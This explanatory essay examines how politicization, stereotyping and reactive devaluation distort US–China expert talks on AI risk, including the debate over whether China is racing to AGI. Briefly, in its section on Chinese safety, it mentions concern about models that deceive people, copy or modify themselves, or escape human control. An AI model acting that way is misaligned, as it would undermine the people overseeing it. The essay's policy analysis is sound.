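# Politicization and Stereotyping in US–China Expert Discussion of AI Risk

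## What the terms mean and how people judge a rival's proposals

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers in both countries also study how those models might fail or help someone do harm. Many of these dangers would affect both countries. For example, a model that helps criminals write malicious software could be used by criminals in either one. For that reason, officials, scientists and policy scholars from the two countries have been trying to discuss AI risk together, even as their governments compete over technology, trade and military power. People on each side often suspect, sometimes correctly, that the other side makes technical claims to gain an advantage in that competition.

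An early example concerns one phrase in the national plan for AI research and industry that China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published in 2017. The phrase sets a goal for 2030. In one English translation, China is to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world", while a widely read translation has "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told an audience, "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI." Chinese has no articles, so the original could mean one such center or several, and the phrase doesn't mention dominance. Schmidt's claim had some basis, since the same sentence of the plan also sets the goal of world-leading AI theory, technology and applications. But between them, the translation and Schmidt's paraphrase turned a target for research and industry into a declaration of intent against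 other countries.

A speech like that can misrepresent a document for several reasons. Politicization means judging or using a technical question according to its effect on a political contest instead of the evidence. A congressional aide who prefers the more alarming translation because it will help pass a spending bill has politicized the plan. So has a Chinese diplomat who insists on the milder one because it weakens the argument for export controls (here, US limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China). A reader with poor Chinese who misunderstands the phrase has only made a mistake, which a better dictionary will fix.

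Stereotyping means assuming that a person or institution has a trait because one believes it of their whole country. Suppose a computer scientist in Beijing publishes a method for detecting when a model deceives its users. An American reader stereotypes her if he decides that the method serves the Communist Party only because she works in Beijing. A Chinese reader does the same to a researcher in Berkeley if he assumes that she speaks for the US government when she warns about a dangerous model. Either guess might be true, but both readers have overlooked differences between institutions in the same country. A laboratory at a Chinese military university, for example, has a quite different relationship to the state from that of a student group at a civilian university.

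The assumption of malice goes further. It means treating hostile intent as settled before looking at what the other side says or does. Someone who looks first and then concludes that a rival is hostile is not assuming malice, and that conclusion may be sound.

In mutual criticism, each side criticizes the other's evidence and arguments, and accepts the same in return, without attacking the other's motives. The criticism can be harsh. An engineer may tell a foreign colleague that her test set is too small and that her results do not support her main claim, as long as he shares his own test set when she asks. The only reply he must avoid is "you would say that", because it attacks her motives. A side that criticizes the other's data while withholding its own is not practicing mutual criticism, however polite it is.

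### Official talks and unofficial ones

Diplomats sort talks between rival countries into tracks. Track I means official talks between governments. Serving officials speak from positions their ministries have cleared, and their words can commit or embarrass a state. The US and China held their first Track I meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Track II means unofficial talks between experts who speak for themselves, such as university researchers, think-tank scholars, company scientists, and retired officials and officers. Organizers sometimes use "Track 1.5" for a meeting that serving officials attend in a private capacity.

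Unofficial dialogue has a history well outside AI. The Harvard psychologist Herbert Kelman worked for decades on a version for Israelis and Palestinians, in which academics brought together politically connected people from both sides to analyze their conflict in private. He saw this as research as well as peacemaking, because he learned things about the conflict from it that he had not learned from theory. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to the Pugwash conferences as another precedent. American and Soviet scientists kept sharing their views there through the Cold War, while cooperation between their governments seemed remote. Their continued contact does not prove that they changed anything, but the political scientist Emanuel Adler has argued that arms control experts gave the two governments a shared understanding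 of the nuclear problem, which later agreements drew on.

A few months after the Geneva talks, Sun and Zhang (2024), both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* that talks between governments run a risk of politicization that direct contact between technical experts and scholars does not. In their account, politicization shifts attention from the technology to the bilateral relationship, and the discussion stalls on restrictions and sanctions before it reaches the risks that both countries face. They added that the two governments expect different things from the talks because they assess the risks differently and have different aims at home.

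As a remedy, Sun and Zhang proposed that Track II experts meet before an official round to find a preliminary consensus, or at least establish where the two sides disagree, and meet again afterwards to review what the officials had discussed. They also wanted a narrower agenda with more case studies, divided into two parts. The first would cover the technology itself, including bias, weaknesses in models and whether people can keep control of a system. The second would cover its use, including misuse by non-state actors, unemployment and military applications.

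The same article shows how hard it is to say what counts as politicization. Sun and Zhang trace the trouble to American strategic competition and describe US technology policy as suppression, which is one side's view of the dispute. Many in Washington would reply that export controls are a separate matter and that the Chinese side politicizes AI talks by bringing them up. The two sides cannot make progress on this disagreement until someone specifies which question they are discussing. Chip controls have no bearing on whether a certain test detects deceptive behavior in a model, but they clearly affect what each government would trade for joint testing, and raising them in that discussion is part of a delegate's job.

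The degree to which participants "speak for themselves" also varies. Chinese universities have Party committees, and American think-tank scholars often come from government and hope to return. Sun and Zhang suggest that the two governments might authorize Track II dialogues, which would make the talks a more useful channel but leave participants a little less free to speak for themselves.

### Misunderstanding or disagreement

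Ó hÉigeartaigh's optimism rested on an argument he had published in 2020 with Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu. The five treated mistrust, especially between American and Chinese scholars, technologists and policymakers, as one of the biggest barriers to cooperation on the ethics and governance of AI. They argued that people usually underestimate how much of this mistrust is sustained by misunderstanding rather than by real disagreement about principles.

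They found misunderstandings in both directions. Western commentators had described China's social credit system as a single score for 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars who studied it found many separate schemes, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores and many of the measures aimed at fraud and local corruption. Westerners tended to assume that China cares little about data privacy, although its government had banned more than 100 apps for violating it. Figures circulated in the United States for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese observers tended to assume that all Western societies resemble America, and so missed how much European privacy law differs from American law. Language made the problem uneven, since Chinese researchers usually read English and few Western researchers read Chinese.

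The five named differences that remain after the errors are corrected, such as the relation between the individual and the state and how closely the civilian and military sectors should work together. They argued that such differences need not prevent agreement. Countries do not need common standards in every area of AI, and people who disagree about first principles can support the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Critics object that everyone may be able to sign the resulting rules only because the rules commit nobody to anything. The five took this danger seriously, and replied that a rule with several independent justifications may hold up better than a rule with only one.

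The examples are good, but the five do not measure how much mistrust comes from error and how much from accurate knowledge. An American who has learned exactly how social credit works may still be appalled by the use of AI to track the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, and the five list that tracking among the possible sources of mistrust. Their evidence that principles already overlap includes the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which one of them, Zeng, had helped to draft. They also wrote before October 2022, when the United States imposed broad controls on chip exports and gave Chinese experts a grievance that better translation could not remove. Even someone who understands a rival perfectly may have reason not to trust it, because a government that means no harm today may change its intentions once it has the advantage.

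### The same proposal under different names

Psychologists who study negotiation have found that many people interpret a proposal differently once they know who made it. Rating a proposal lower because a rival made it is called reactive devaluation. These reactions complicate the expectation that better information will reduce mistrust caused by error.

Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and two colleagues ran the best-known test in the last years of the Cold War. They asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area to rate the same plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, and told each person that it came from President Reagan, a group of unnamed policy analysts, or the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Later accounts usually report that 90 percent rated the plan favorably when it was attributed to Reagan, 80 percent when it was attributed to the analysts, and 44 percent when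 it was attributed to Gorbachev. Most of the effect was therefore a penalty for the rival, since Gorbachev's name lowered support by 36 points from the analysts' result while Reagan's raised it by 10.

The 44 percent who rated the plan "favorably" include both people who thought it good for the United States and people who thought it even-handed, so the figure does not measure how many wanted to sign it. The paper was still under review at a journal in 1991, and most readers know the experiment from summaries and Ross's own writing, such as Ross (1995), *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

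Stronger evidence comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where participants had more at stake than the pedestrians in California. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) ran three studies, reported in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. In the first, Israeli Jews read a real Israeli peace plan that was attributed either to the Israeli government or to the Palestinians. They rated their own government's terms lower when they were told the plan was Palestinian. In the second study, which used a Palestinian plan, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated the plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

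In the second study, when the researchers attributed a proposal to the Israeli government, which was then dovish, Arab participants and Jewish hawks thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. This bears on stereotypes because someone who knew only a participant's nationality would have predicted some of these reactions wrongly. American and Chinese experts on AI also belong to factions at home, and an American who opposes his own government's technology policy may discount its proposals as heavily as a Chinese official does.

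Maoz and colleagues devoted their third study to one possible reason that readers judge the same text differently when it carries a different author's name. In this explanation, which they called construal, readers fill in what the terms mean, and they do so differently for different authors. For example, "regular inspection of large computing centers" could mean two visits a year by an agreed team, or it could mean foreign intelligence officers in the server room. Two readers who assume these different meanings will disagree about the proposal because of a detail that nobody has written down yet. Arguing over motives will not settle their disagreement, but asking for the missing detail might.

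People who judge proposals this way seldom notice that they do. In an address that the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross said people are right to think that others see the world through ideology and self-interest, but fail to see "that the same thing applies to them." He also argued that trying harder to be objective about an opponent's view makes the bias worse. If he is right, reminding participants to be fair at the start of a meeting will not do much.

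### Mirror images and the bad-faith model

The experiments measure a single judgment. Two older studies of the Cold War examine the general picture of an enemy, which changes more slowly and which each new judgment has to fit.

Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Moscow-born American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked with strangers. *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961) reports that they saw America the way Americans saw the Soviet Union. Each people believed that the other country was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its citizens, that those citizens had no real sympathy with the regime, that the government could not be trusted, and that its policy bordered on madness. Bronfenbrenner also described American schoolchildren looking at photographs of a Soviet road lined with young trees. One child thought the Russians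 had planted the trees to stop people seeing what was beyond the road. When the teacher asked why Americans plant trees along roads, the children said it was for shade and to keep down the dust.

Conversations with strangers are not a representative sample, and the two sides' similar views of each other need not be equally false. The similarity is only a limited warning that people who feel certain about the other side believe they are responding to facts, and equally certain people on that side believe the same.

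In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), Ole Holsti studied how such a picture survives contrary evidence by analyzing the public statements of John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. He coded Dulles's remarks about the Soviet Union on scales for the hostility of its policy, its strength, its success, and how good or bad it was overall. In periods when Dulles saw less hostility, he also saw the country as weaker and less successful, and his overall judgment of it did not improve. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the decision to economic need and suggested that the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons.

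In the bad-faith model, a person has a fixed picture of a rival and treats even its concessions as proof of hostility. Holsti studied only Dulles, and relied on his public statements. Dulles's economic explanation for friendly Soviet conduct was also plausible, since the Soviet Union did need the labor. Still, it is worrying that he had explanations ready for both friendly and hostile conduct, and that both led him to conclude that the Soviet Union was hostile.

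A little arithmetic shows where such a model goes wrong. Take an observer who gives 80 percent to the idea that a rival is malicious and 20 percent to the idea that it is sincere. The rival then makes a concession; say it opens a laboratory to foreign inspectors. The observer thinks that a malicious rival would do this with probability 0.5, perhaps to gain time, and a sincere one with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, weights each idea by how well it predicted the event:

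P(malice | concession) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.40 / 0.58 ≈ 0.69

If a malicious rival refuses half the time and a sincere one refuses one time in ten, a first concession lowers the observer's belief in malice from 80 to about 69 percent. A second and third concession, if each is independent of the others, lower it to about 55 and then 41 percent. A refusal at the outset would instead have raised it to about 95 percent, and it would take nearly three concessions to offset one refusal. Even an observer with no bias can therefore lose trust faster than they gain it.

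If the observer instead thinks that malicious and sincere rivals are equally likely to concede, the two probabilities cancel, and his belief in malice stays at 80 percent whether or not the rival concedes. Even if he reads every document and attends every meeting, his expectations prevent anything he learns from changing that belief.

The full bad-faith model needs a third set of numbers, in which a malicious rival is more likely to concede than a sincere one. If the observer swaps the original figures, giving 0.9 to the malicious rival and 0.5 to the sincere one, a concession raises belief in malice from 80 percent to about 88 percent. This is logically possible, since concessions can be bait, but a refusal must then lower belief in malice, to about 44 percent, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original 80 percent. A person who grows more suspicious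 both when the rival concedes and when it refuses is violating the rules of probability. A colleague can check for this error by asking what the rival could do that would lower the person's estimate.

The immovable observer is right about many gestures, because they are about equally likely whether or not a government is malicious. A malicious government can easily issue a communiqué praising safety, so someone who stays at 80 percent after reading it has reasoned well. Opening a laboratory, by contrast, is riskier for a government with something to hide. The likelihoods therefore need evidence of their own, such as a record of how often governments that later proved hostile had made the same kind of concession. Assuming malice means assigning the likelihoods without checking such evidence.

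### When a proposal's source is evidence

Telling people that they have overestimated a rival's hostility sometimes helps. Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara tested this for American political parties in *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (2020), a set of studies with 4,282 participants in total. They asked participants how members of the other party would react to something the participants' own party had done, and compared the guesses with the real reactions. The guesses were consistently too negative. When the researchers told participants how far off they had been, the participants became less inclined to attribute bad motives, such as deliberate obstruction, to the other party. Those with the largest errors changed the most.

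The result supports the mechanism that Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors had in mind, within limits. Lees and Cikara had survey data showing what the other side really thought, and they had no stake in the dispute. Nobody can show comparable data to an American official who wonders what Beijing intends, or to a Chinese official who wonders about Washington. A correction also reduces suspicion only if the suspicion was exaggerated.

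The discount in the experiments may not have been a mistake at all. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, observed that it is "not necessarily irrational" to think that what is good for an adversary is bad for oneself. When people are unsure what a proposal is worth, they can reasonably treat other people's support for it as information, including an enemy's. A Californian pedestrian in the 1980s could not work out how a cut in missiles would affect each arsenal, but he knew that Gorbachev had advisers who could. He could reasonably take Gorbachev's support as a sign that the cut favored the Soviet Union.

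The objection also applies to the study by Maoz and colleagues. Their Israeli readers rated an Israeli plan lower because the researchers had attributed it to the wrong source, but a false attribution would also mislead someone who weighs sources sensibly. The experiments therefore show only that people take the source into account, not that they give it too much weight. Showing that would require knowing how much weight the source deserves, and no one has a figure for that.

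The source of an AI proposal may deserve considerable weight. A treaty inspector can count missile silos, but it is much harder for an outsider to check what a laboratory has trained or how it tested the result. Whoever proposes a safety standard usually knows whether their own country's models would pass. An American reading a Chinese company's plan for sharing data may reasonably consider that Chinese law obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work. It is also reasonable for a Chinese scientist reading an American plan to restrict dangerous models to consider that Washington already restricts chip sales to China. Neither is stereotyping if the fact is relevant to the proposal and they still consider what the proposal says.

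Yet a rival's support can also count in a proposal's favor. Malhotra and Ginges studied Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, and their results contradicted the prediction that people want whatever the other side does not. One likely reason is that both parties have to carry out a peace agreement, and terms that only one of them likes will probably fail. Much of AI safety also depends on both sides. A promise to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals does little good if laboratories in the other country are unwilling to do the same.

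It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI experts. The participants in the devaluation experiments were not specialists in the plans they judged, and they read only a short text that they could not test. An AI researcher can often run the code and may have known their counterpart for years, which should reduce the influence of the proposer's name. But other factors could increase it. Experts are good at finding technical reasons for conclusions they hold on other grounds, and some have employers, funders or governments that would punish them for visibly agreeing with the other side. The conflicts also differ, because land gained by one people is lost by the other, whereas an accident with an AI system could hurt both countries.

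A simple experiment could test whether experts mark down a rival's proposals because of their source. Researchers could give American and Chinese specialists the same protocol for testing a model, attribute it at random to Stanford, Tsinghua or nobody, and let half of each group run the code before rating the protocol. If the rival's name lowered ratings only among those who could not run the code, the experts would be using the source as a stand-in for evidence they lacked, which is sensible. If it also lowered ratings among those who had run the code, the lower ratings would be much harder to defend.

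## The belief that China is racing to AGI and neglects safety

Many American officials and technologists believe that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and will neglect safety to get there first. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, although definitions vary. The belief combines three claims: that China competes with the United States in AI, that its government is racing to AGI in the hope of lasting dominance, and that it does not care about safety. Any of them could be true without the others. A government can compete hard without racing to AGI, by putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals. A government racing to AGI might still fund a lot of safety research, because it would not want to lose control of the system.

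Hardly anyone disputes that China competes in AI. Its 2017 plan aimed for world-leading AI by 2030, and Chinese companies now publish some of the best open models, which anyone can download and run. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describes how such models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics, so that China's AI strategy and its manufacturing strength reinforce each other. This is a serious challenge to American industry, but it concerns the spread of existing technology and doesn't show whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI.

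### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the same Commission gave official standing to the idea of an AGI race. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, modeled on the secret American project that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a Pentagon rating that would give the project priority for supplies. All 12 voted for the report. One, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI."

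The published evidence supports the claim that China is pursuing AI, rather than the claim that it is racing to AGI. The commissioners found that Beijing had made AI a research priority, wanted to lead the world in science and technology, and was developing AI for military uses such as autonomous vehicles and decision-making. They described China's results as mixed, with the United States ahead in models and total computing power, and the US and its partners ahead in advanced chips. Critics who went through the 793-page report counted only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

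The critics also found technical mistakes in the commissioners' text. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", although OpenAI is a company. Its definition of AGI contradicts itself, since it covers systems "as good as" people but also requires them to beat the sharpest human minds at every task, so Congress could not have used it to tell when the project had succeeded. The naming errors matter less because they don't show that the claims about China are wrong, but they do suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the draft.

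The lack of evidence about China's intentions is more serious. In the commissioners' defense, they received classified briefings and could put findings in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence that the public cannot read. But they could offer the same defense if they had no evidence, so outsiders cannot give it much weight.

A supporter of the project could also argue that if AGI brings lasting dominance, the United States should get it first whatever China is doing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) answers this argument by accepting its premises. It assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. A state that expects its rival to become unbeatable then has a strong reason to stop that rival, by force if necessary. The paper concludes that a race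 would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy at home.

Some of those who had warned most loudly about Chinese competition came to a similar view of the project. Eric Schmidt had once told an audience that China would dominate AI by 2030. In March 2025, Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reported that he had written a policy paper with Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps a cyberattack.

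### How American companies promoted the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh has become the best-known critic of the belief that China is racing to AGI. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI" and that the real race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think current methods will probably not be enough to reach it. They added that Chinese leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a large state investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. They still expected China and the United States to remain rivals in AI.

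One of his co-authors on a later paper set out the history in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That account begins in 2017, when, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won large Pentagon contracts. When California considered a bill in 2024 to require safety testing of powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take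 the lead on AI." In its 2025 submission to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Companies use the race with China to argue for different policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cites the danger of China getting powerful AI first as a reason for tighter export controls. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips those controls cover, replies that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both may be sincere, since they disagree about what winning would mean. But "we must beat China" can support either stopping or continuing chip sales, so it is little help in choosing between them without further argument.

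Transformer's account shows who gains from the belief, which is a good reason to check whether the belief is true but doesn't show that it is false. A company can profit from a true warning, and the article acknowledges that some who give this warning have legitimate concerns. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which it names among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Dismissing Altman because he wanted money, or Transformer because of its funder, would be the same mistake as rejecting a Chinese safety proposal because a Chinese official made it.

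The critique is stronger when it discusses China itself. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industry. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which had broad effects over decades but gave no one a sudden, permanent victory. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a machine that surpasses humans. As with the 2017 plan, English readers can find an ambition in the translation that Chinese readers might not see in the original.

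But official language has changed a little. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer fairly interprets this as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any approach. The earlier AI+ Initiative did not mention general AI, though, and anyone who cites that omission as evidence should also count the later mention.

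### A belief that could make itself true

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", partly because acting on it could make it true. If American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, a cautious official in Beijing has to allow that they may mean it. The obvious precaution is to race as well, and Americans would then take the Chinese program as proof that they had been right.

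Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, saw a small example of this belief's effects at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The Trump administration had just declared a race for global dominance in the first line of its AI Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The belief also hinders discussion in Washington. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. That reply was about whom the proposal would help and did not address whether the rules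 would make AI safer.

None of this shows that China has begun to race in response. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and advised the United States not to provoke it. If China did start racing, the cause would be hard to establish, because Ó hÉigeartaigh could blame American rhetoric while Helberg could say that China had always meant to race.

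### The case that the race is real

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, three of China's leading AI developers, have all said they want to build AGI. Their ambitions matter even if the Chinese government does not share them, because it can direct or support a private company much more easily than it can start a laboratory from scratch. A company that reached AGI for commercial reasons would also put it within the government's reach. The US government worries about American companies for similar reasons.

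Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, makes the strongest argument that Chinese restraint is involuntary. He told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely, and that many were impressed "to the point of despair" by Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. Leaders of China's top laboratories had complained for months that they lacked the computing power to work at the frontier, and some had said they might never catch up. These complaints suggest that they wanted to compete but could not.

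Remler's explanation fits the financial figures at least as well as the rival one. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time Transformer published its account, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese companies may spend less because they care less about AGI, or only because they have less money and fewer chips. However, Remler's evidence is about laboratories, and the disputed claim is about the government. Chinese engineers may well want more computing power for AGI while their government would rather use it in factories.

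A chip shortage may also have shaped the government's preferences. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, says that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plentiful data from particular sectors and few advanced chips. Chinese leaders might have chosen this course anyway, but if they chose it because they had no alternative, they might change their minds once they had the chips. How Chinese companies and ministries use any large new supply would therefore be good evidence. Using most of it to train ever larger general models would support Remler's account, while spreading it among factories, hospitals and local governments would support Ó hÉigeartaigh's.

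Beijing also has reason to understate its ambitions. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in earlier negotiations, including those over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Chinese officials claimed their country was behind and won better terms. A Chinese diplomat who says his country is not interested in AGI might be telling the truth, or might hope the Americans will slow down while China catches up.

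### What could count against the belief

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described this suspicion to the same newspaper. He said people in the American AI community are so sure that AGI will transform the world that they cannot believe China is not focused on it too. When China talks about applications, they wonder whether this is a "fake out" to cover a secret AGI program somewhere in the mountains. Elsewhere, Sheehan has warned that policymakers are working from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities.

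Nobody can prove that China has no secret AGI program, since a plan for AI in factories or a speech about safety could be a cover story. But if people treat a plan that mentions AGI as proof of a race and a plan that omits it as proof of deception, they are using the bad-faith model, and no Chinese document could change their minds. They need to say which observations would count against their belief.

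A large secret AGI project in China would leave traces, as the atomic bomb project did. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American and British journals, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to a secret bomb program. An AGI program of the kind American laboratories are attempting would need enormous numbers of chips in a few places, the electricity to run them, and many of the country's best researchers. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power. The leading Chinese companies also keep releasing strong models for anyone to download, which would be an odd thing for the government to allow if it expected a permanent advantage from keeping them secret.

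How much should the absence of such traces count? Take an observer who gives 30 percent to the idea that China has a large hidden program. Suppose he thinks that such a program would escape notice 40 percent of the time, and that if there were none he would see no suspicious signs 95 percent of the time. The figures are invented, but they show the effect of finding nothing:

P(program | no signs) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.785 ≈ 0.15

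His estimate falls by half. Someone who thinks China could hide the program nine times in ten would barely lower theirs. That person should then explain how China could hide so many chips and so much electricity, and an engineer or an intelligence analyst can examine the explanation.

The test works less well if Chinese scientists follow another route to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Transformer treats these views as evidence that China is not running the American race. The same views could equally mean that a Chinese AGI program would look more like robotics research than a giant data center, and that people who watch only for concentrations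 of chips would miss it.

Jake Sullivan's view makes it a little harder to assume that the secret evidence supports Helberg. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "are not as AGI-pilled as the United States is", meaning they are less convinced that AGI is coming and will decide everything. As Biden's national security adviser, he saw intelligence that the public has not, and he served in an administration that worked hard to keep China behind. He could still be wrong, and there may be things he cannot discuss.

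Several Chinese companies appear to want AGI, but there is so far no good public evidence that the government is racing for it. This could change within months, especially if Beijing concludes that the United States is close to AGI. People who doubt that the government is racing should therefore say in advance what would change their minds. An order to pool the country's chips, the disappearance of leading researchers into closed institutes, or a sudden end to open model releases would each be a strong reason to reconsider.

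### Whether China neglects safety

The claim that China ignores AI safety is easier to test, because safety work produces rules, papers and test results. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from officials and experts in both countries. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. China's main committee for cybersecurity standards told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their findings show that such concern exists among people who write Chinese standards and advise the government, but not how common it is.

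Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side tells its own people, which also makes their findings less likely to reflect diplomacy. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method they discussed. Two of them then independently judged whether the countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and discussed any differences until they agreed.

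The overlap on risks was at least moderate in every category except privacy. It was strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. Both sides also wanted to consult people from companies, universities and government, and to use AI to improve safety. They agreed less about methods. For example, both favored testing models before and after release, but they often meant different tests.

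The Chinese and US governments both worry about AI helping people misuse dangerous chemicals, but they approach the risk differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models give out information about hazardous chemicals, and classed this as "content security", a category that also covers gambling and pornography. In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden asked how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what that person could already find on the internet. A model could refuse every forbidden question in the Chinese test and still help a chemist who asked a series of seemingly harmless ones. American documents also discussed AI that persuades people or escapes human control much more, although Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about loss of control. One Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later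 draft dropped the reference.

The evidence for this overlap has several limitations. The researchers took some of their government documents from a Concordia AI report on AI safety in China, so those documents naturally show an interest in safety. They did not formally measure how often their coders agreed. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The documents also contain only what governments and companies say they will do.

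Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported newer figures from Concordia AI on safety practice in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese regulators have also become more concerned with what AI systems can do, after years of concentrating on what they may say. But only five of 10 leading Chinese developers reported the results of any safety evaluation alongside a release in the past year.

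Developers needed to publish only one set of results with one release to count, so half of them published none with any model they released that year. They may have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders cannot know. The growth in research does not make up for this, since a university can publish excellent work on deception in models without any company ever applying it. The 60 percent rise is also hard to interpret without knowing how many papers there were at the start, or how fast AI research as a whole was growing.

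The evidence contradicts the claim that China does not care about safety, but it supports a narrower complaint that many leading Chinese companies do not publish their safety test results. The five Chinese developers that reported nothing could answer this complaint by publishing results with their next releases. A Chinese reader could make a similar complaint about the United States, citing the revoked executive order or Vice President JD Vance's remark in 2025 that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" as evidence that Washington had stopped caring. That reader would be overlooking the American companies that test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, much as Americans who say China does not care about safety overlook the Chinese standards committee.

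## The official talks in Geneva in 2024 and their return in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the American side left disappointed. American officials who doubt that China takes AI risk seriously can cite that experience.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had authorized the talks six months earlier, when they met in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced then that the two countries needed an emergency line for AI, like the red telephone of the Cold War, the Los Angeles Times reports. The United States sent technical experts to Geneva, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China instead sent political and foreign policy officials, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy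 and Schonander, 2026).

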